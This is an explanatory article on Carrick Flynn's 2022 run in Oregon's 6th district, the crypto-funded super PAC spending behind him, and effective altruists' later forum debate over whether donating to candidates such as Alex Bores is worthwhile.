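# Carrick Flynn's 2022 run for Congress and effective altruism's debate over electoral politics

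## The 2022 primary in Oregon's 6th district

Carrick Flynn, an American researcher on AI governance and pandemic preparedness, ran in 2022 for the Democratic nomination in Oregon's new 6th congressional district. It was his first campaign. Protect Our Future, a political committee funded mostly by Sam Bankman-Fried, founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, spent more than $10 million to help him. He lost to Andrea Salinas, a state legislator, by two to one. Flynn had spent years working among effective altruists, and MIT Technology Review's *Inside effective altruism* described him as the movement's first candidate for political office.

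Effective altruism (EA) took shape in the late 2000s around the question of how people with means can do the most measurable good. Its early answers included cheap health measures in poor countries, such as mosquito nets against malaria. A growing part of the movement, the longtermists, came to prioritize dangers that could cut off humanity's future, such as biological weapons and advanced AI. Some effective altruists "earn to give", taking highly paid work to donate the proceeds. Bankman-Fried was one of the best known of them in 2022, before a jury convicted him of fraud.

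### Flynn's background and platform

The campaign presented Flynn as a poor rural Oregonian who had succeeded. He grew up in Vernonia, a timber town in the Coast Range, and was homeless for a time after a flood destroyed his family's house. He attended the University of Oregon on a scholarship and then went to Yale Law School. After that, he spent five years abroad on legal and human rights work, researched the risks and benefits of AI at Oxford, and then took a post at Georgetown University in Washington, according to VanderHart's (2022) report for Oregon Public Broadcasting (OPB), *What does a crypto tycoon want with Oregon's new congressional district?*

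Flynn began studying pandemics in 2015. He helped write a prevention policy that became part of a White House proposal, and he gave Congress's decision to drop the plan from the 2021 infrastructure bill as a key reason for running. He had moved back to Oregon in 2020, when the pandemic hit, and rented a house in McMinnville. In 2021 he earned about $44,000 as a consultant to Open Philanthropy, a foundation close to effective altruism that spends the fortune of the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna.

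Flynn campaigned on preventing pandemics, and AI came up mainly as part of his résumé. But his website listed pandemics below technology jobs, universal health care and bipartisanship, and the super PAC's advertisements praised him as a friend to seniors and a creator of jobs. The interviewer in *Podcast interview with Carrick Flynn*, posted on the EA Forum, the movement's discussion site, recalled knowing little more during the race than that Flynn was "against pandemics and would like to spend money to make them stop happening".

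The state legislature drew the 6th district after the 2020 census gave Oregon an extra seat in Congress. OPB's *Andrea Salinas wins Democratic primary for new Oregon congressional district* (2022) describes it as running from Portland's southwestern suburbs through wine country to Salem. About a fifth of its residents are Latino. Nine Democrats entered the primary. OPB (2022) explained before the vote that the candidate with the most votes would win without a runoff. A modest share could therefore be enough.

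Salinas had the support of unions, Planned Parenthood and the state's main conservation lobby. One weakness, according to Willamette Week's *The 6th District Food Chain* (2022), was that she had chaired the state House redistricting committee, announced her run for the new seat eight days after the legislature approved the map, and lived outside the district. She answered that the state senate president had created the district. Two other candidates, the Intel engineer Matt West and the investor Cody Reynolds, held cryptocurrency themselves and put their own money into the race.

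### The money

American law separates a candidate's campaign from the outside groups that support it. In 2022, an individual could give a campaign up to $2,900 per election, and the campaign decided how to spend the money. A super PAC may take donations of any size from individuals, companies and unions, but it may not give money to a candidate. It can only pay for its own advertisements, mail or canvassing.

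The Congressional Research Service's *PACs and Super PACs in Federal Election Campaigns* (2024) explains that this split is based on concerns about corruption. Courts accept limits on gifts to candidates because a donor can give in exchange for favors. The Supreme Court considers spending that a group plans without the candidate less useful to the candidate and harder to trade for favors, so it holds that the Constitution's protection of speech rules out a limit. This reasoning doesn't apply when the two sides plan together. If a super PAC produces an advertisement in consultation with a candidate, or at the candidate's request, the law treats the cost as a contribution, and the ordinary limits apply. In one of the Flynn advertisements, a local mayor praises him while Flynn smiles and says nothing. Willamette Week's *How Oregon's New Congressional District Could Become a Colony* (2022) attributed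 his silence to these rules.

Protect Our Future appeared in January 2022 and announced that it would support candidates who took pandemic planning seriously. According to the itemized list in ProPublica's *Protect Our Future Pac Independent Expenditures*, the PAC made its first purchases for Flynn on February 22, twelve weeks before the vote, buying $540,600 of television time and $815,976 of digital advertising. Monahan noted at the time, in *Cryptocurrency Billionaire's Political Action Committee Spends Early and Big*, that this was early for a television purchase of that size.

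The running total then climbed quickly. Protect Our Future PAC's *24/48 Hour Report of Independent Expenditures* (2022) put it at $4,792,963 on March 31. The PAC reported $6,991,211 on April 22 and $10,220,112 on May 4, a day after a single television purchase of $1.3 million. It was also active in other primaries, but spent far less in each. Willamette Week's *Where Else Sam Bankman-Fried Has Scattered His Cryptocurrency Fortune* listed five other candidates at that stage, all with records as legislators, each backed with between about $970,000 and $1.9 million.

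Two more super PACs joined in April. House Majority PAC, which is close to House Democratic leaders and normally spends against Republicans, bought $939,477 of advertising for Flynn. Its spokesman said only that backing him was a step toward keeping the House. Justice Unites Us, a new group whose stated aim was to support Asian American and Pacific Islander voters, spent about $846,000 on Flynn, who is white. The money probably paid for canvassers, since Jaquiss's *Independent Expenditures for Congressional Candidate Carrick Flynn Approach $6 Million* reports an April 5 expenditure of almost exactly that sum for door-knockers.

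Voters could not know before the primary who had funded Justice Unites Us, because the group had started spending only in April and its first donor report was not due until after the vote. Justice Unites Us PAC (2022) filed the report on May 20, three days after the primary, and listed a health care advocacy organization as the donor. When reporters called, the organization denied any knowledge of the gift. The group then corrected what it called a typo and named Protect Our Future as its sole donor. Willamette Week's *Three Political Action Committees Supporting Democratic Candidate Carrick Flynn* reported these events and also noted that Bankman-Fried had given $6 million to House Majority PAC. All three committees behind Flynn had therefore taken money from Bankman-Fried, either directly or through another committee. The gift to House Majority PAC does not prove that it backed Flynn in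 exchange for the money, though Flynn's rivals had suspected this from the start.

BOLD PAC, the campaign arm of the Congressional Hispanic Caucus, was Salinas's largest outside supporter. Willamette Week put its spending at nearly $1.5 million, but CHC BOLD PAC (2022) reported $1 million, which matches the federal data in ProPublica's *Oregon's 6th District House Race*.

| Committee | Aim | Spent in the primary |
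|---|---|---|
| Protect Our Future | For Flynn | $10,452,690 |
| Protect Our Future | Against Salinas | $935,705 |
| House Majority PAC | For Flynn | $939,477 |
| Justice Unites Us | For Flynn | about $846,000 |
| BOLD PAC | For Salinas | $1,028,301 |
| League of Conservation Voters Victory Fund | For Salinas | $199,137 |

That makes about $13.2 million on Flynn's side and $1.2 million on Salinas's. Flynn's own campaign raised another $1.1 million, some of it after an appeal on the EA Forum.

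### The backlash

Criticism began with the first advertisements. In February, West's campaign manager said that a "tax-dodging billionaire in the Bahamas" had no place in Oregon politics and was buying a seat for a friend. Flynn's campaign manager, Avital Balwit, replied that Flynn had never met or talked to Bankman-Fried. In March, West filed a complaint with the Federal Election Commission, alleging that the timing of the super PAC's advertisements showed that it had special access to the Flynn campaign's stock footage. Flynn's campaign denied the allegation.

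House Majority PAC's entry turned scattered complaints into a joint protest. VanderHart (2022), in *National Democrats appear to be picking a favorite*, reported on April 12 that six of the other eight candidates, including Salinas, had issued a statement calling the move "unprecedented and inappropriate" and asking the committee to let Oregon's voters choose. Senator Jeff Merkley, who had endorsed nobody, called it "flat-out wrong". BOLD PAC's chairman objected that national Democrats were spending against a Latina candidate in a district with many Latino voters. Salon's *“Unprecedented”: Oregon Dems angry after Pelosi PAC and crypto-bro backed newcomer* reported that at a press conference, the physician Kathleen Harder called Flynn a "phantom candidate" and Reynolds said Flynn never came to events in person.

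The same day, Willamette Week reported in *Carrick Flynn, Crypto-Backed Candidate in New Congressional District, Has Rarely Voted* (2022) that Flynn had been registered to vote in Oregon since he was 18 but had voted in 2 of the 30 elections open to him since 2008. He had not voted in the 2020 presidential election. Balwit replied that he had spent many years abroad and had just voted in a county recall. Jeanne Atkins, a Democrat and former secretary of state, was unconvinced because Oregon mails ballots to its voters wherever they live.

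On a podcast, Flynn expressed sympathy for Timber Unity, a group that opposes carbon regulation. He also said of the northern spotted owl, whose protection had cost timber towns jobs, "It's an owl, looks like other owls." Willamette Week's *Democratic Congressional Candidate Carrick Flynn Says He Has an Emotional Affinity* (2022) reported the remarks on April 25. Several environmental groups rebuked him, and the National Wildlife Federation Action Fund pulled back from a plan to spend $200,000 on advertising for him.

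His campaign's answers were not quite consistent. His spokesman told NPR that Flynn had misspoken, in a story Michigan Public carried as *Bitter feuds and crypto ties* (2022). In Willamette Week's *Carrick Flynn Says He's No Instrument of Crypto Cash* (2022), Flynn denied saying what critics heard and urged people to listen to the podcast again. He said he was "emphatically not" a Timber Unity supporter, but that conservation had devastated the town he grew up in. Brian Clem, a Democratic former legislator from Salem, said the owl comments made him consider voting for Flynn for the first time.

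Clem's comments appeared in Willamette Week's *Six Residents of His District Give Their Impressions of Carrick Flynn* (2022). In the same article, the mayor of Salem complained that he knew Flynn only from television and glossy mail, and a Yamhill County farmer said that people there called Flynn "Mr. Creepy Funds". Flynn's old civics teacher remembered him as the smartest boy in the class, and a county commissioner who had taken him on a forest tour found him awkward but "very real". Flynn said he had knocked on fewer than 500 doors.

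Despite the "crypto candidate" label, Flynn said that he had no background or interest in cryptocurrency, and nothing in his platform contradicts him. The Democratic pollster David Shor, who had known Bankman-Fried's circle before it was rich, told HuffPost that its members "really were genuinely obsessed with preventing pandemics". Bankman-Fried also gave $2 million to another committee that openly sought to elect friends of the industry, so he had little need to hide that aim behind Flynn. But voters had reason to wonder about Bankman-Fried's motives, because he was lobbying Congress over how to regulate his business and never explained at any length why he had chosen this race.

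Flynn and Sam Bankman-Fried were said never to have met, but they had other ties. Flynn was friends with Sam's brother Gabriel, whom he had known since at least 2019. Gabriel ran Guarding Against Pandemics, an advocacy group that Sam funded and that endorsed Flynn. The president of Protect Our Future donated to Flynn's campaign. Flynn and Sam were also Facebook friends, though the only contact anyone found between them was a "Like" from 2018. These ties make the support easy to understand, but they don't amount to coordination, which would require the campaign and the super PAC to have worked together on the advertising.

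### The vote

In early May Flynn led in the polls, according to Willamette Week. The Salinas campaign then released its own poll, which showed her four points ahead, within the margin of error. On May 11 Protect Our Future began running advertisements against her, its first negative advertising in any race that year. Willamette Week's *Crypto Billionaire's Super PAC Goes Negative in Final Days* (2022) reported that one advertisement called Salinas "a lobbyist for a corporation accused of driving up drug prices". Public disclosures listed her as a lobbyist in 2014 and 2015 for Express Scripts, which manages prescription drug benefits. Her campaign said that her former firm had listed her by mistake. She also used the attack to raise money.

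Flynn lost to Salinas by a wide margin. He conceded before 10 p.m. on May 17 and offered to knock on doors for her, Monahan reported that night in *Crypto-Backed Oregon Congressional Candidate Loses to Andrea Salinas*. In the final count, reproduced in Ballotpedia's *Cody Reynolds*, Salinas had 26,101 votes, or 36.8 percent, and Flynn had 18.4 percent, which works out to about 13,050 votes. Reynolds and the former county commissioner Loretta Smith came next, each with about 10 percent in the early returns. Salinas won the seat in November by 2.4 points.

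Outside groups spent about $1,010 for each vote Flynn received and $47 for each vote Salinas received. Excluding the advertisements against Salinas, Flynn's figure is about $940.

These averages don't show how much each additional vote cost. Some people would have voted for Flynn without seeing an advertisement, and others may have turned against him because they saw too many. The averages also hide the difference between early and late spending. The first advertisements introduce an unknown candidate to voters, while later ones reach people who have already made up their minds. If, hypothetically, the first $2 million had won Flynn 10,000 votes and the next $11 million only 3,000, the average would be $1,000 a vote, but the early votes would have cost $200 each and the late ones nearly $3,700. Reynolds's result may reflect a similar pattern. He spent $2.7 million, about a fifth of what Flynn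 and his supporters spent, and had roughly half of Flynn's share in the early returns, although a comparison of two different candidates is weak evidence.

A donor deciding whether to give more needs to know how many votes the extra money would add and whether those votes could change the winner. Flynn lost by about 13,000 votes. Even if each additional vote had cost no more than the average, tying would have taken another $13 million.

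## The case for funding candidates, and the dispute over the estimates

Flynn's supporters reasoned from expected value, which is calculated by multiplying the value of each possible outcome by its probability and adding the results. They argued that Congress controls so much money and law that even a small chance of winning a seat could be worth more than a sure benefit elsewhere. Effective altruists already accepted this logic for risky research and new charities. They called it hits-based giving, in which a donor backs many long shots and expects a few large successes to make up for the failures.

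### Snyder-Beattie's calculation

Andrew Snyder-Beattie posted the best-known appeal for Flynn on the EA Forum in early February 2022, more than two weeks before Protect Our Future bought its first advertisements. He led Open Philanthropy's grantmaking on biosecurity but wrote in a personal capacity, and he described Flynn as a close friend. In *The best $5,800 I’ve ever donated (to pandemic prevention)* (2022), he estimated what the seat was worth and how much a donation would improve Flynn's chances.

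Snyder-Beattie started with the Biden administration's $65 billion plan to prevent pandemics, almost none of which Congress had funded. He thought that members did not oppose the plan, but that none had made it a core issue. Flynn would make it one, and had promised to assign a full-time staff member to it. Snyder-Beattie supposed that having Flynn in Congress would raise the chance of eventually passing something that large by 1 in 500, which works out to an expected $130 million in additional pandemic spending.

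Snyder-Beattie had heard that candidates for Congress spend more than half their campaign time on the phone asking for money. Flynn's campaign wanted $1 million for the primary and had raised over $200,000 before launching. If donors met the target at once, Flynn would get back 250 hours, which Snyder-Beattie guessed would add more than 2 percentage points to his chance of winning. At $1 million for 2 points, giving would be worthwhile if Flynn's election would do more good than $50 million donated elsewhere. On these figures, a gift of $2,900 would free about 44 minutes of Flynn's time and have a 1-in-17,000 chance of changing the result.

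The estimate combined facts (the size of the plan, the donation limit and the fundraising target) with guesses (the 1 in 500, the 250 hours and the 2 points). Snyder-Beattie called the last two guesses conservative but gave no evidence from other campaigns. He also assumed that the campaign would eventually raise the $1 million, so he counted only the time a quick donation would save, not what the money itself might buy.

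Snyder-Beattie noted that the first dollars of pandemic spending do more good than later ones, and thought this might reduce the plan's estimated $130 million value by up to a factor of ten. At that extreme the plan would be worth $13 million, and Flynn's other work in Congress would have to supply the rest of the $50 million threshold. As evidence that it could, Snyder-Beattie pointed to the nearly $5 trillion Congress had spent the year before, about 100,000 times the threshold. But a representative has one of 435 votes in one of two chambers, and critics doubted that a new member could have passed even the pandemic plan.

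Snyder-Beattie's best argument was about the donation limit. Large foundations had taken over most of the good projects that small donors might once have funded, but no foundation or billionaire could give Flynn's campaign more than the legal maximum. He was proud that his gift "wasn't replaceable". This was true of rich donors, but his calculation assumed that other small donors would have replaced it in time.

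### Direct donations and super PAC money

Supporters argued that a $2,900 donation to Flynn's campaign was still useful after Protect Our Future had spent millions, because a campaign can use its own money in ways a super PAC can't. Commenting on a post-mortem by Zach Stein-Perlman, a forum member who followed elections closely, a user named Garrison noted that campaigns have to hire staff and get on the ballot, which no outside group can do for them. Campaigns also pay lower rates for television time and, he thought, make better advertisements. David Manheim added that Flynn's advantage in direct fundraising was smaller than the totals suggested. By the end of April, Flynn's campaign had raised just under $1 million and Salinas's had raised $600,000, while two other losing candidates had raised or lent themselves more than Flynn.

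Stein-Perlman (2022), in *Choosing causes re Flynn for Oregon*, guessed that a dollar given directly to the campaign was worth less than twice a dollar given to a super PAC. He reasoned that campaigns, like super PACs, buy advertisements, and would not do so if they had much better uses for the money. Both arguments can be right, because Garrison's applies mostly to the first few hundred thousand dollars, which pay for an office and a staff, while Stein-Perlman's applies to the last dollars a campaign spends.

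Aaron Gertler, a former forum moderator, donated early, after talking with two members of what he saw as a scrappy and overstretched campaign. He had not considered that a super PAC might step in, and he wrote in May that he might not have donated if he had known one would spend millions.

### Flynn's chances and the value of a dollar

Stein-Perlman had objected within hours of the appeal that readers did not appreciate how unlikely Flynn was to win. Voters didn't know his name, he had never served in government, and his rivals had endorsements from state officials. Stein-Perlman's instinct was to put Flynn's chance at about 5 percent, unless the campaign knew something he didn't. Supporters in the same thread gave figures between 20 and 50 percent, citing Flynn's fundraising, his life story and the open seat. Seven forum members recorded forecasts, which ranged from 32 to 44 percent.

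Flynn's loss is weak evidence about which estimate was right. A candidate with a 5 percent chance of winning loses 95 times in 100, and one with a 40 percent chance loses 60 times, so the loss favors the lower estimate by a factor of about 1.6. Flynn also received 18 percent of the vote, well above the 10 percent Stein-Perlman had expected.

The value of a donation depends on how much it changes a candidate's chance of winning, so a low chance doesn't by itself make the donation wasteful. Stein-Perlman added a note to his comment within three days, calling donations "highly effective" in expectation, although he still preferred a fund for longtermist projects.

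His post-mortem, written on the night of the primary, was mainly about how the community had made its decision. He estimated that individual effective altruists had given about $900,000, many of them following prominent members who announced their own donations within a day of the appeal. He argued that before urging others to give, prominent members should offer at least a rough reason to think that extra money would change the outcome, and should check it with someone who knows elections. Manheim replied that Snyder-Beattie had offered such a reason and that the campaign's supporters had consulted experts. Stein-Perlman accepted that Snyder-Beattie's estimate was better than nothing but thought it far too optimistic.

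When a reader asked Stein-Perlman for his own estimate, he put the effect of one more dollar at about 1/500 million of an election. Snyder-Beattie's figures work out to 1/50 million, ten times as much. At Stein-Perlman's rate, the seat would have to be worth $500 million to justify a donation. But Snyder-Beattie was writing about a new campaign short of money, while Stein-Perlman was writing about a long-shot candidate in a race that already had plenty. Stein-Perlman said a dollar would do more in a closer or cheaper contest, and that he would want to read the research before trusting his figure.

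A commenter called Bluefalcon estimated that each dollar spent on an ordinary House primary adds a 1 in 2 million chance of winning, assuming that $1 million buys an even chance. Stein-Perlman thought this too crude to use. Bluefalcon replied that a crude estimate deserves respect until someone produces a better one. However, the estimate is an average, so it probably overstates what the last dollar adds.

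Other commenters warned against drawing broad conclusions from one defeat. One said the movement's political data specialists had considered donations a good investment early on but not later. Garrison worried that a general suspicion of politics would badly hurt future candidates, who would depend on quick donations from other effective altruists. Stein-Perlman agreed that one result proved little about campaign donations, and called giving to Flynn "totally reasonable".

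### Praise that was hard to contradict

Oliver Habryka, who runs the related forum LessWrong, had criticized the appeal on other grounds. He thought Flynn would very likely be much better than current members of Congress. But he thought the post read like marketing, with far more effusive praise than effective altruists normally give in references, and he doubted its claim that Flynn had saved "potentially thousands of lives" in India. He also expected that anyone who spoke against Flynn would be "pretty severely socially punished", so readers would hear only favorable things about him.

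In the thread under *The best $5,800 I've ever donated*, Habryka also said he wanted such posts to let readers tell whether a candidate is good by effective altruists' standards, by the political world's, by both or by neither. Flynn's childhood poverty, for example, might help him with voters, but it was no evidence that he would be good at the job.

This was partly a reaction to the top comment, in which Ryan Carey had asked people to think twice before posting about the race because local media might pick up their posts. Carey replied that he was asking for political tact and that people were free to dispute any of the facts. Habryka accepted that he had read too much into the comment. Snyder-Beattie conceded that he had not checked the India story thoroughly. He then went through the documents with Habryka, and they agreed that the evidence supported the story.

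The dispute over whether people would be punished for criticizing Flynn continued after the election. Gertler thought Habryka was wrong and that a solid argument against Flynn would not have hurt anyone's reputation much, though he agreed that people had tolerated weak arguments for Flynn more than weak arguments against him. Stein-Perlman replied that fear of punishment is enough to silence people, even if no punishment would follow. As slight evidence for this, one person later said privately that they had stayed out of the discussion partly to avoid angering other commenters.

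### Early money in primaries

Supporters could cite a 2017 study by the political scientist Adam Bonica, which found that early fundraising strongly predicts who wins contested primaries but not general elections. Candidates who fall behind early tend to drop out within 90 days, and those who raise money attract help from professional party organizations. Primary voters often don't know the candidates and can't choose by party, so advertising can influence them more.

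One forum member applied Bonica's model to Flynn, assigning him about 90 percent of the money in the race, and got a predicted chance of winning of about 85 percent. The race is a poor test of the model because Flynn's share came mostly from super PAC spending, on a scale far outside an ordinary primary. The forum member concluded that donors should give modest early sums to many candidates with local roots rather than spend heavily on one race.

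Bonica cautioned that cause and effect could run the other way, because donors like to back probable winners. Owen Cotton-Barratt, a researcher in the movement, suggested that early money might just be a sign of who can win support from voters. If so, local politicians could learn very little from Flynn's fundraising. By mid-April he had raised 60 percent more than Salinas in itemized donations, but only 2.5 percent of his came from Oregon, compared with 80 percent of hers. A local Democratic official counted fewer than 10 contributions to Flynn from Oregonians outside his family and more than 750 to Salinas.

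### Eth's lessons

Daniel Eth, a researcher who had given Flynn the maximum donation and urged others to do the same, published the lessons he drew from the campaign just after the vote. Flynn had finished second of nine despite handicaps that a better-prepared candidate could avoid, and Eth thought he would probably have won if he had held local office first. A record in office shows voters what a candidate will do, and the connections made there bring endorsements. Eth considered both especially important for candidates backed by large super PACs, because voters will wonder what the donors want.

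Voters treated Flynn as an outsider even though he grew up in the area. Eth concluded that someone who moves to a district and spends years in its civic life is better placed than someone who has just returned home. He also advised future candidates to practice speaking like politicians. He advised every eligible effective altruist to vote in every election, because voting takes little effort and who voted is public record.

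Eth also guessed that more than 30 percent of American effective altruists would have at least a 20 percent chance of reaching Congress if they committed to a community and learned to campaign. The Oregon result can't support this guess, because Flynn had about $13 million in outside support. Very few other candidates from the movement could expect that much, although Eth argued that Flynn had no large advantage that they couldn't also have.

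Eth also thought the information from the race might be worth its cost. Garrison agreed, saying the race had shown that a lot of money is not enough to win. Stein-Perlman replied that some people already knew that. His February comment had pointed out that Flynn lacked a local reputation and endorsements, and any experienced campaign manager could have added Flynn's voting record. Such information is worth its cost only if it changes what donors do.

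Eth also warned about a mistake in reasoning. Late in the race, he saw effective altruists argue that the contest was very close because the betting site PredictIt gave Flynn and Salinas about a 50 percent chance each, and that even small efforts could therefore decide it. But even odds can also reflect uncertainty about who is ahead. If the final margin were equally likely to fall anywhere from a 20-point win to a 20-point loss, Flynn would have a 50 percent chance of winning, but the chance of a result within one point would be only 5 percent. There were few polls, and most voters in them had not settled on either candidate. Eth didn't think the mistake had led to any terrible decisions, but he advised people to examine arguments more carefully as an election approaches and enthusiasm rises.

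### The estimates for Alex Bores

By 2025, donors' estimates centered on the chance of a close result. That October, Alex Bores, a New York state legislator, entered the Democratic primary for a congressional seat in Manhattan. He had sponsored the RAISE Act, a bill to make large AI developers follow safety plans and report dangerous incidents. Unlike Flynn, he had won elections and had a legislative record on the issue his donors cared about.

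In *Consider donating to Alex Bores, author of the RAISE Act*, Neyman (2025) gave Bores a 20 percent chance of winning and estimated how likely it was that a few more votes would change the result. As a first approximation, he treated all winning margins between 0 and 30 points as equally likely, which makes the chance of a margin under one point 1/30. He put the chance that Bores would be one of the top two in such a close race at 2/3, and the chance that Bores would then lose at 1/2. Multiplying the three gives a 1/90 chance, or about 1.1 percent, that Bores would lose by less than a point. Using a more careful model and an expected turnout of 90,000, Neyman raised his estimate to a 1.6 percent chance of a loss by fewer than 1,000 votes.

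Neyman then assumed that winning one vote takes $300 of advertising, three times his figure for a typical primary, because New York is expensive and the race would be well funded. At that rate, 1,000 votes would cost $300,000 and raise Bores's chance of winning by 1.6 percentage points, or about $190,000 per point. He divided this cost by 2.5 for money given on launch day, since a strong first day attracts endorsements and may scare off rivals, and by 2 for money given during the rest of 2025. He then allowed 10 percent for the risk that Bores's success would provoke opponents of AI regulation to spend more. His final estimates were $85,000 per point on launch day and $105,000 for the rest of the year.

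The value of the seat was still as speculative as it had been in 2022. Neyman multiplied four guesses about AI policy and Bores's career to estimate that electing Bores would reduce the risk of an existential catastrophe by 1 in 5,000.

Michael Dickens, who also writes about where to donate, rebuilt the model with ranges instead of single numbers. He accepted its structure, but his middle estimates for the cost of a point ran from $36,000 to $380,000, a much wider span than Neyman's. Most of the uncertainty came from the price of a vote. Dickens searched for 15 minutes and found one study that put it at $145 in the 1990s and a campaign mail experiment that implied an implausibly low cost. He called the adjustments for early money and for provoked opponents "completely made up", though he thought doubling the value of early money sounded reasonable.

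Bores's early fundraising was better evidence of local support than Flynn's had been. City & State (2026) reported that he had raised more than $260,000 from addresses in the district, about as much as his top competitors had.

In April 2026, two months before the vote, Neyman's *Update on the Alex Bores campaign* (2026) raised the estimate of Bores's chance of winning to 30 percent but lowered the estimated value of a donation. A $3,500 donation was now expected to win about five votes, down from twelve, and raise his chance of winning by a little over 0.01 percentage points, about a quarter of the October figure. Each vote was more valuable because the race looked closer. But a donation could no longer help Bores show early strength, and heavy spending by outside groups had reduced the effect of additional advertising.

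| Estimate | Race | Cost of one added percentage point |
|---|---|---|
| Snyder-Beattie | Flynn, February 2022 | $500,000 |
| Stein-Perlman | Flynn, after the heavy spending | $5 million |
| Neyman | Bores, launch day 2025 | $85,000 |
| Neyman | Bores, April 2026 | just under $350,000 |

### The career cost of a public donation

Neyman also argued that donating could keep someone who might be useful in government from getting a job there, a drawback Snyder-Beattie had not mentioned. Campaign donations are public, and he believed that the Trump administration was probably rejecting some job applicants who had given to Democrats.

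He guessed that there was a 50 percent chance of an administration that discriminated in this way, and a 20 percent chance that such an administration would reject a technical researcher because of a donation. That makes a 10 percent risk for a technical researcher who seeks a government job. He weighed this risk against the benefit of giving $7,000 to Bores and to similar candidates later. For most technical safety researchers, the benefit clearly outweighed the risk. For policy researchers, who were more likely to want such jobs and to face political vetting, the two were close. He advised people in either field against small first donations, which create the same public record with less benefit.

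One commenter replied that nobody looks up donations, and that JD Vance had become Donald Trump's vice president after calling him an idiot. Another objected that federal hiring is a special case. Vance's career is weak evidence about ordinary applicants, and neither side had data on how often officials check applicants' donations.

### Kaufman's change of mind

The clearest evidence that donors learned from Flynn's campaign comes from Jeff Kaufman, a longtime donor in the movement. He hesitated over the 2022 appeal but donated after discussing it with his wife, Julia, and others. Flynn lost, he wrote in *Coming around to political donations* (2026), "and not for lack of funding". The main lesson he drew was to find out early whether a candidate appeals to voters, and that a previous win in a local election is a good proxy for this. For several years he found no candidate compelling enough.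 He then read Neyman's analysis, spoke briefly with Bores and donated to him, reassured that voters had already elected Bores to the legislature.

Kaufman now plans to make political donations his main form of giving because of the donation limit that Snyder-Beattie stressed in 2022, under which the very rich can give a campaign no more than he can. Most charitable money also can't legally go to candidates, and he expects much of the new wealth of employees at the AI company Anthropic to sit in charitable accounts under the same restriction. He published this on June 6, less than three weeks before Bores lost his primary (Washington Examiner, *Micah Lasher wins Democratic primary to succeed Jerry Nadler*, 2026). Kaufman found the conclusion "kind of depressing" because it took him further from helping the world's poorest people, whose need for his money was much easier to see.

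## The case for influencing officials already in office

In July 2022, two months after Flynn's defeat, a forum member using the name iamasockpuppet posted *EA Shouldn’t Try to Exercise Direct Political Power*. It argued that effective altruists would achieve more by influencing existing politicians than by holding elected office themselves, which would do no good at best and some harm at worst. The author claimed no expertise in politics, but complained that donors had moved large sums without any basic public analysis of why Congress had not funded the pandemic plan.

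The proposal was narrower than its title suggests. The author did not oppose individuals running for office or working on campaigns, and regretted that nobody had suggested joining a congressional staff. The author also praised Guarding Against Pandemics, the group Gabriel Bankman-Fried ran, for endorsing five sitting Republicans. One commenter thought that the author had confused individual candidacies with a movement seeking power, and that most of the post's arguments applied only to the movement. The author replied that Flynn's campaign had been a movement effort, and that the national press had portrayed it as one.

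### The power of a new member

In the last full Congress before the post, 14 of the 101 new representatives were the primary sponsor of a bill that passed. Seniority decides who gets the important committee positions, and the average member had served 4.5 terms. Party leaders often bypass the committees and bring bills straight to the House floor, where they rarely allow open amendment. In the five Congresses from 2009 to 2018, the share of bills that any member could freely amend peaked at 18 percent and ended at zero. The author concluded that influence over the leaders had become more important and holding a seat less so.

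The 14 in 101 figure is weak evidence by itself because the post gave no figure for senior members, and most bills fail regardless of who sponsors them. Snyder-Beattie's case for Flynn had also assumed from the start only a 1-in-500 improvement in the plan's chances, so showing that Flynn would probably have failed does not refute it.

Several commenters argued that a seat could bring influence over the long term, since incumbents usually win re-election and gain seniority. Even a junior member can recruit colleagues, or introduce a bill that has no chance yet to get an idea discussed. One commenter suggested that in a narrow Democratic majority, Flynn could refuse to vote for a spending package unless it included money for AI safety. But Republicans won the House in November 2022, an outcome the forecast cited in the post gave an 87 percent chance, and they still controlled it in 2026. Flynn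 would have spent his first two terms in the minority, where his party's leaders would not have needed his vote to pass a budget.

The author also pointed to two recent groups of newcomers: the Tea Party Republicans, who failed to repeal Obamacare, and the left-wing Democrats known as the Squad, who failed to pass the Green New Deal. Commenters answered that repeal had failed by a single Senate vote, that the penalty for going without insurance did disappear, and that such movements can take decades to succeed. Another commenter thought the comparison unfair because both groups wanted highly partisan laws.

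### What became of the pandemic plan

The post attributed the plan's failure to the budget calendar and the Senate. The White House had sent Congress its 2022 budget request in April 2021, five months before it published the plan. The next request did include $88.2 billion in pandemic funding over five years (White House, 2022), but a representative elected in November 2022 would take office on January 3, after most of the negotiations were over. The author thought the Senate was the more likely obstacle, because most bills there need 60 of 100 votes to overcome a filibuster and House members can't vote on them in the Senate.

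The timing turned out to be even worse for Flynn than the author expected. President Biden signed the year's $1.7 trillion spending package on December 29, 2022, five days before Flynn's term would have begun. It contained the PREVENT Pandemics Act, written by Senators Patty Murray, a Democrat, and Richard Burr, a Republican. The act created a federal pandemic office and improved how public health data is collected. Axios' *Congress' pandemic prep effort receives mixed reviews* (2022) reported that it brought no major new funding for preparedness. The package also left out the $10 billion Biden had requested for Covid-19, which Republicans considered unnecessary after earlier spending.

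The package passed the Senate by 68 to 29, according to the Association of American Medical Colleges. Two sitting senators had achieved a bipartisan reform without a dedicated champion like Flynn in the House, but they had not obtained the money, which was what Flynn's supporters wanted most. Murray had a separate bill to spend $4.5 billion a year on public health, and all its cosponsors were Democrats. Lobbyists seeking the full sum would have met the same resistance as Flynn.

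### The danger of joining one side

The author also worried that a movement with its own members of Congress would become a faction of the Democratic Party. Only about 3 percent of effective altruists placed themselves on the right, and almost all lived in districts that only a Democrat could win. Any who were elected would have to vote on every issue, including those on which the movement has no position. Republicans might then stop joining the movement or working with it, and might undo reforms it had supported. Democrats could not make up for the loss of Republican support, because they had controlled the House, the Senate and the presidency together for only four years since 2000, and had the votes to overcome a filibuster in only one of those years.

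Running for office also gives opponents a reason to look for damaging material about the movement. The author doubted that any professional researcher had done this before, and feared that even unsuccessful attacks would hurt recruitment on college campuses. One commenter added that in primaries the attackers would be other Democrats, whose hostility could cause problems for student groups. Others were less worried, because Flynn's rivals had attacked his cryptocurrency money and largely ignored effective altruism, and because the movement could stop running candidates if the attacks became too damaging. The author thought the rivals had focused on cryptocurrency because it was the easier target.

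One supporter of running candidates said that people with this view were more eager to see effective altruists run as Republicans, for the reasons given in the post. Running as Republicans would help with the partisan problem, but such candidates would probably be hard to find, given the 3 percent figure.

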